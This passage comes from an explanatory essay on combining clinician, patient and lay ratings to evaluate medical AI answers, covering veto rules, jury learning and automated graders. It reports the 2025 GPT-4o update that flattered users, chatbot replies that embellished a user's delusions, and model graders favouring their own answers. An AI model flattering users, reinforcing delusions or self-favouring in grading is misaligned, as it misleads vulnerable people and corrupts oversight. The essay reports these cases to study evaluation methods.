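| First note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.00 | No |
| Second note | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.40 | Yes |

For the first note, the model has to predict 1 for the larger camp and 0 for the smaller one. It can do this only with a viewpoint of 0.5 and a score of zero, and adding supporters from the larger camp wouldn't change either number. In this simple case, the score is the average of the two camps' ratings minus 0.5. The method therefore works much like giving each group equal weight and setting a high threshold, except that it finds the groups itself.

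The real algorithm also penalises large values so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is 0.15 for the rater and note scores and only 0.03 for viewpoints, so the model tends to attribute support to viewpoint when either could explain it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty acts as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with 20 ratings would then need an underlying score of about 0.58 to reach 0.40.

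A health panel would struggle to use this method. The algorithm can't infer viewpoints from ratings of a single answer, and X fits its model to about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. X also keeps only one viewpoint dimension, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). With four clinicians among 20 raters, that dimension might capture a preference for long answers instead of medical training. An evaluator who already knows which raters are clinicians can instead require a minimum level of support from both clinicians and lay raters.

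The harder problem is that clinicians and lay raters differ in what they know. The model treats a split between the two groups as a difference of viewpoint, regardless of which side is right. It would block a false claim that lay raters like and clinicians reject, such as the one about the antacid. It would also block a true statement that lay raters dislike, such as that antibiotics won't help a cold. A myth that both groups believe would pass. The rater term has the same drawback as rescaling, because it treats clinicians' justified strictness as a habit to be corrected.

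The method suits disagreements about standards better. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used the same model to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both support. Neither side had a set of correct answers to appeal to. Once clinicians have checked the facts, a developer could likewise look for wording about emergency care that suits both cautious and relaxed patients.

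### Safety vetoes and false alarms

A group veto lets one group reject a response on its own. If a majority of clinicians can veto, the chest-tightness answer fails because three of the four clinicians rejected it, regardless of what the other 16 raters think. An evaluator can also attach a veto to particular criteria, so that an answer is rejected if it fails any one of them.

AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes a veto of the second kind, part of a rubric that a Stanford team led by Bonnie Armstrong published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2026. Language models rewrite radiology reports in plain language, and raters grade each version from 1 to 3 for clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity. A report that gets the lowest grade on any of these except verbosity must not go to the patient, so even an accurate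 report fails if its tone is unacceptable. Lay participants helped develop the rubric.

The researchers compared the rule's decisions with what raters thought should happen to each report. The decisions matched the raters' views in 91.2% of assessments by 19 lay participants and 95.8% of assessments by 12 radiologists. In a larger test with 80 lay participants and 480 reports, they matched only 73.5% of the time. Those participants' grades also agreed only moderately with the reference grades (kappa 0.43). One lay rater's lowest grade is therefore a weak reason to withhold a report, though it may be a good reason to have someone else read it.

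Some proposals limit the veto to serious faults. *A Systematic Literature Review on Integrated Deep Learning and Multiagent Vision-Language Frameworks* recommends that AI-written pathology reports fail automatically if they contain severe hallucinations (invented findings). Raters would still have to agree on which hallucinations are severe.

If any single rater can veto an answer, false alarms multiply as the panel grows. When each rater wrongly objects to a safe answer with probability $a$, and raters err independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ raters objects is

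$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* suggests a realistic figure for $a$. In the study, 15 experts judged the same ten explanations, and 12.7% of their judgments were that an explanation was not safe. Some of these objections may have been justified, but the experts hardly agreed on which explanations deserved them. Pairs of experts disagreed 21.9% of the time, compared with the 22.2% (2 × 0.127 × 0.873) expected if the objections had fallen at random. With objections this scattered, giving each of the 15 experts a veto would be expected to block about 87% of the explanations.

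The next table uses 12.7% as the false alarm rate and an invented figure of 60% for the chance that each clinician notices a dangerous fault.

| Rule for withholding an answer | Safe answers withheld | Dangerous answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| The only clinician objects | 13% | 60% |
| Any of 4 clinicians objects | 42% | 97% |
| At least 2 of 4 object | 8% | 82% |
| At least 3 of 4 object | 0.7% | 48% |
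| Any of 20 clinicians objects | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 5 of 20 object | 10% | Nearly 100% |

Requiring two objections from four clinicians catches more dangerous answers and withholds fewer safe ones than relying on one clinician. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous. If any of the four clinicians can veto an answer, they catch nearly all ten but also withhold about 415 safe answers. If two have to object, they catch about eight and withhold about 80 safe answers. Withholding a safe answer can also harm the user, who may get no advice or look for it somewhere worse.

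The last row of the table is too optimistic, because clinicians share blind spots, such as the skin-thickness myth, and adding more clinicians with the same training might not reveal them. Letting any single rater veto an answer for bias would also withhold many answers, including about half of those in Pfohl and colleagues' study if three equity experts rated each one.

A clinicians' veto is easiest to justify on factual criteria. If a clinician has to name the fault, such as the claim about the antacid, a second clinician can check it, which reduces false alarms much as the two-objection rule does. An unlimited veto would let clinicians impose their own tolerance for risk by rejecting every reply that recommends waiting until morning. Patients have a good claim to their own veto on matters such as humiliating language, if a second patient agrees.

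### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's account shows how such a model can be released when experts have doubts but cannot veto it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. The small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But according to OpenAI, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective impressions, and it chose to release it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest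 mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

The case supports giving expert doubts more weight, but it is less clear that a veto would have worked. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. A veto that required experts to name a failed criterion would therefore not have stopped the update. A veto that allowed experts to act on vague unease might have stopped it, but nobody outside the company knows how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

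A better rule for such cases might be to delay a release when experts are uneasy, until someone has tested for a specific fault. Users' approval couldn't have settled this question, since people may well enjoy an answer because it flatters them.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and system prompts, and more ways for users to test models and give feedback before release. More user testing would help if the earlier sample was too small or the trials too short, but it could also add more votes for a flattering model.

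## Reporting the disagreement and training automated graders on it

An evaluator can publish the ratings as they are, or train a model to predict how different people would rate an answer. Both options keep information that would be lost by reducing the ratings to one verdict, but someone still has to decide how to use that information.

### Three ways to report the twenty ratings

The simplest report gives each group's acceptance rate. For the chest-tightness answer, the rates are 25% for clinicians, 83% for patients and 70% for community raters. A hospital that requires clinical approval can reject the answer on these figures. The rates don't show what the clinicians objected to or whose view should prevail. They are also imprecise for a single answer. When one of four clinicians accepts, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate among clinicians in general runs from about 1%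 to 81%, so group scores are more useful as averages over many answers.

A full distribution also shows how strongly people feel. Suppose the 20 raters had used a five-point scale, with a 4 or 5 counting as acceptance.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Community raters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

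Two clinicians gave the answer a 1, the lowest rating, while three of the four lay raters who rejected it gave it a 3. A reader who mainly wants to avoid disasters can act on the two 1s, and a reader interested in the typical reaction can use the median of 4. But if the evaluator publishes only the bottom row, readers can't see that both 1s came from clinicians.

The shortest way to report the disagreement is a score with a flag, such as "65% accept, raters disagree". The evaluator might add the flag whenever one group's majority differs from the overall majority, as the clinicians' does here. A flag fits on a leaderboard and helps readers find the answers to examine. But it leaves out who objected and how strongly, and the evaluator's rule for adding it also affects the result.

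A flag also requires several ratings of each answer, because predicting disagreement is hard. When Borgohain and Mariathas gave a model numerical summaries of the full text of HealthBench cases, it predicted which cases had split physicians no better than chance. They cite a study of eye images in which a model could pick the disputed image from a pair 78% of the time, so the task may be easier when the source of doubt is visible.

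### Training on the spread of ratings

With majority labels, the chest-tightness answer counts as acceptable in the training data, exactly like an answer that all 20 raters accept. Training on label distributions preserves the difference. The model outputs a probability $p$ that a rater will accept the answer, and training minimises

$$L = -0.65\log p - 0.35\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.65$. With the majority label it would be $-\log p$, which keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1.

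The 65% is still a pooled vote, so it depends on how many people the evaluator recruited from each group. A predicted percentage also doesn't show who would reject the answer, which was the main complaint of Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) in *Jury Learning*.

Their solution was a model that predicts each rater's rating from the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to. It resembles a system that recommends films based on a user's past ratings and those of similar users. But nobody has rated the new text yet, so the model has to compare it with texts the rater has already judged.

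Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard model, which makes one prediction for everyone, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Information about raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each rater's individual identity reduced it to 0.61. Group membership gave less than a third of the improvement. In a health panel, too, knowing that a rater is a clinician may be less informative than knowing how that clinician has rated other answers.

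Jury learning uses these predictions as follows:

1. The user fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in them, for example six women and six men.
2. The system draws matching people from the dataset and predicts each person's rating.
3. It averages the 12 predictions, or takes a majority vote if the verdict is yes or no.
4. It repeats the draw many times, then reports the median jury's verdict and how many juries decided otherwise.

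The system can also find the smallest change of jury seats that would reverse the verdict. When online community moderators designed their own juries, they chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the training data contained, and 14% of the classifications changed. For comments rated by ten real people, the model's prediction of the average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard model.

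The number of jury seats each group gets acts as its weight. At the acceptance rates above, a jury of six clinicians, three patients and three community raters would give the chest-tightness answer 6.1 of 12 votes on average. With a seventh clinician in place of one community rater, the answer would get 5.65 and fail. The user can see and change the jury's composition, but can't use the system to determine which jury is right.

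The method also needs a large pool of people who have each rated many items. The 20-rater panel couldn't fill seven seats with clinicians. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that repeated ratings and information about raters are often missing, especially for new tasks.

### Predicting the ratings of small groups

Developers can now ask a language model how a group would react. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic. They compared the estimates with the ratings of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

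That standard is lower than it sounds. If 70% of a group would accept an answer, one member's yes/no vote estimates that share with an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the average of four votes it is 0.0525, or a typical error of 23 percentage points. A panel of 20 would typically be off by about 10 points. A model's estimate is therefore most useful to a developer who would otherwise ask one patient or none.

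To study smaller groups, Amin and colleagues used DICES, a dataset from 2023 with more than 100 safety ratings of each chatbot conversation and the raters' age, race, gender and education. The tested model's error rose steadily as they narrowed the group, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. It was also generally higher for less common racial groups. Part of the rise may occur because narrow groups have fewer raters, which makes their true average rating less certain.

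Human participants also did better than most models at predicting which comments would divide men and non-binary people. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, because the model switched from estimating the group's opinion to applying a definition of toxicity. Similarly, a model asked how many patients would find a reply cold might instead judge whether the reply meets a textbook standard of empathy.

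*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can replace a human rater. It draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's rating and measures how much disagreement changes. The model passes if the data show with reasonable confidence that disagreement grows by no more than 10%. On DICES, four of 11 models passed with all raters pooled. Of those four, only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

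Passing 13 tests is harder than passing one, and a model can fail just because the data are too noisy. Still, all three models failed in the same group, and the pooled test did not show this.

Predicting a group's average is also easier than reproducing the disagreement within it. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues in which language models generally predicted human disagreement poorly. In Amin and colleagues' study, repeated estimates from the same model barely varied, so running a model 20 times is a poor substitute for asking 20 people. None of these studies tested how well models predict patients' or clinicians' ratings of medical answers.

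### The need for one number

One objection to reporting the 25%, 83% and 70% separately is that it only postpones the choice of how to combine them. A developer must either release a model or hold it back, and training needs a single reward for each response. Gordon and colleagues accept that a choice is necessary for classifiers, writing that no classifier can please every user, so "we have to make a choice". Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from experts' disagreement instead of averaging it away, but any such method must still rank one response above another.

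The objection is correct, but postponing the choice has advantages. A hospital and a patient charity can apply different rules to the same published ratings. A developer who stored each rater's vote and group can retrain the model later with new weights. Sometimes the details of the disagreement also make the choice unnecessary, as when the clinicians object only to a sentence the developer can delete.

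A developer could also combine the judgments into a single reward without a weighted average, by rewarding the response that patients prefer among those that clinicians accept. This is still an aggregation rule, and it gives clinicians a veto, but outsiders can understand it and argue about it.

Whether the choice between expert and lay raters changes a model ranking depends partly on how many models are ranked. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the preferences of crowdworkers and screened experts on 2,885 pairs of AI responses, using only pairs on which each group's two raters agreed with each other. The groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of pairs but ranked the six models identically. Jha estimates that the same differences would have an 86% chance of changing a ranking of ten evenly spaced models and would almost certainly change a ranking of 20.

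A developer who compares a few very different models may therefore get the same ranking from experts and lay raters. Training is more sensitive to the choice of raters because it uses the label of every pair, and each reversed label rewards the other response.

### What agreement with physicians establishes

Developers check an automated grader against reference labels and then use it on answers that no human will rate. The grader therefore carries the choice of raters into every later score. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, as Borgohain and Mariathas report. Random guessing would score about 0.5. HealthBench's developers found that physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time, and that the grader agreed with physicians within the same range. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the 78% raw agreement between pairs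 of physicians across the whole dataset.)

This result suggests that the grader agrees with a physician about as often as another physician would, but that doesn't make it as good as a panel. If each physician independently gives the right verdict 87% of the time, two physicians will agree on 77% of cases (0.87² + 0.13²), while a perfect grader would agree with each of them on 87%. A grader that agrees with physicians on 77% of cases would therefore make about as many mistakes as one physician.

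The automated grader's mistakes may also distort scores more than an individual physician's. When many physicians share the work, one person's leniency partly offsets another's strictness, but a single grader applies the same biases to every answer. If it counts hints about emergency care as explicit instructions, it will overrate every model that writes vaguely.

The choice of comparison can also make a grader look better than it is. Agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with one physician, because a consensus contains fewer individual mistakes. In Philipp and colleagues' German study, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of 0.694, while pairs of physicians averaged 0.612. When the researchers compared physicians with the consensus of the others, the physicians' kappa was 0.709, slightly above the grader's.

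The same study found two problems that an agreement score can hide. Four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than graders from other model families did. Most model graders almost never abstained, even though physicians abstained more often on harder questions.

When human raters hardly agree with each other, an automated grader that matches their level of agreement has shown little. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass their test when human agreement was below an alpha of 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In Jafari and colleagues' study, agreement among the psychiatrists was below 0.2 on seven of the eight scales, so matching it would show very little about a grader.

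### Agreement with experts and with lay users

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4 as a grader with both experts and lay users. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 questions from their own field and chose the better of two answers to each question, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and ten lay users per field did the same.

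| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

The experts agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 11 or 12 percentage points less often. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. In their explanations, experts pointed out harmful or false claims that GPT-4 overlooked. GPT-4 tended to consider a more detailed answer clearer, while experts often preferred a short one that a client could absorb.

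The exact figures deserve little weight. All of GPT-4's percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests each was calculated from 25 questions. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on one question per field, and the gap between lay users and experts is four or five questions. The paper's P value of less than 0.0001 for that gap would be far too small.

Jha found a gap in the same direction with three newer models and a much larger, general-purpose dataset. The models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Both papers suggest that developers may have trained the models mainly on lay people's preferences, but neither tested this. Jha's models were also unreliable, reversing their preference on 24% to 45% of items when the two responses swapped places.

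Automated graders don't always agree more with lay people than with experts. Chi and colleagues had two language models grade emotional support. The models agreed substantially with clinically trained annotators, whereas lay raters often missed instances of endorsing. The models were newer than GPT-4 and applied definitions of nine specific behaviours, while Szymanski and colleagues mainly asked which answer was better overall. A detailed rubric can probably bring a grader closer to the standards of the people who wrote it.

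### One grader or a jury of graders

A vote can combine labels from several automated graders, as it can with human raters. Reese and colleagues had three models apply the study's seven psychosis criteria to the 64 replies, then compared the results with the labels the two human raters agreed on.

| Grader | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi | 0.56 |
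| Majority vote of the three | 0.74 |

The jury did no better than Gemini alone. Voting corrects Gemini only when both other models are right, and it introduces an error when both are wrong and Gemini is right. But only a comparison with the human labels showed that Gemini was the best grader. The three models averaged 0.66, so a developer who couldn't tell which was best would have gained from using a jury.

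The overall figures also obscure large differences between criteria. On whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, Gemini matched the human labels perfectly and the jury reached 0.97. On whether a reply embellished a delusion, the jury reached only 0.34. In one such reply, Llama advised a user who believed that hostile forces wanted their powers to create a protective barrier. A developer who saw only the overall figure of 0.74 might trust the jury to catch replies like this.

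Since neither human rater had clinical training, clinicians might also have labelled some of the replies differently.

### Why a clinically validated grader can miss what patients care about

Suppose clinicians and patients each judge 1,000 answers and agree on 900. The other 100 are medically sound, but patients reject them as dismissive. A grader that copies the clinicians perfectly agrees with them 100% of the time and with patients 90% of the time. Despite these high scores, it accepts all 100 answers that patients found dismissive.

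Adding more clinicians or answers to the check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the check contains no patients' labels. If the developer then trains a model on the grader's scores, a dismissive tone won't lower those scores, and dismissive replies could become more common.

The problem is harder to notice when the rubric has no criterion for what patients want. The seven criteria that Reese and colleagues developed with clinicians count any advice beyond a referral, and any encouragement to continue the conversation, as a fault. A reply that recommends seeing a psychiatrist and then stops would pass all seven. There may be good clinical reasons for this caution, but Jafari and colleagues note that people can experience a chatbot's refusal to engage as invalidating. Even perfect agreement between graders and clinicians wouldn't show whether someone with psychosis would follow the referral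 or close the app.

A grader validated only on lay raters would have the opposite weakness and might accept the antacid claim. Pooling all the raters doesn't solve this when one group is much larger. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different standards, and a model that followed the larger group usually passed.

Developers can instead validate the grader against each group separately. Jha also recommends reporting who supplied the reference labels and keeping each rater's individual labels. Omar and colleagues' test needs at least three ratings per answer and often works with about 100 answers, though yes/no verdicts require more. Running it separately for clinicians, patients and community raters would take at least 900 ratings, or about 60 hours in total at the 239 seconds per answer that Bologna and colleagues' physicians needed. Most developers could manage that, but this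 validation only tests criteria already in the rubric, so patients also need to help decide what the rubric contains.
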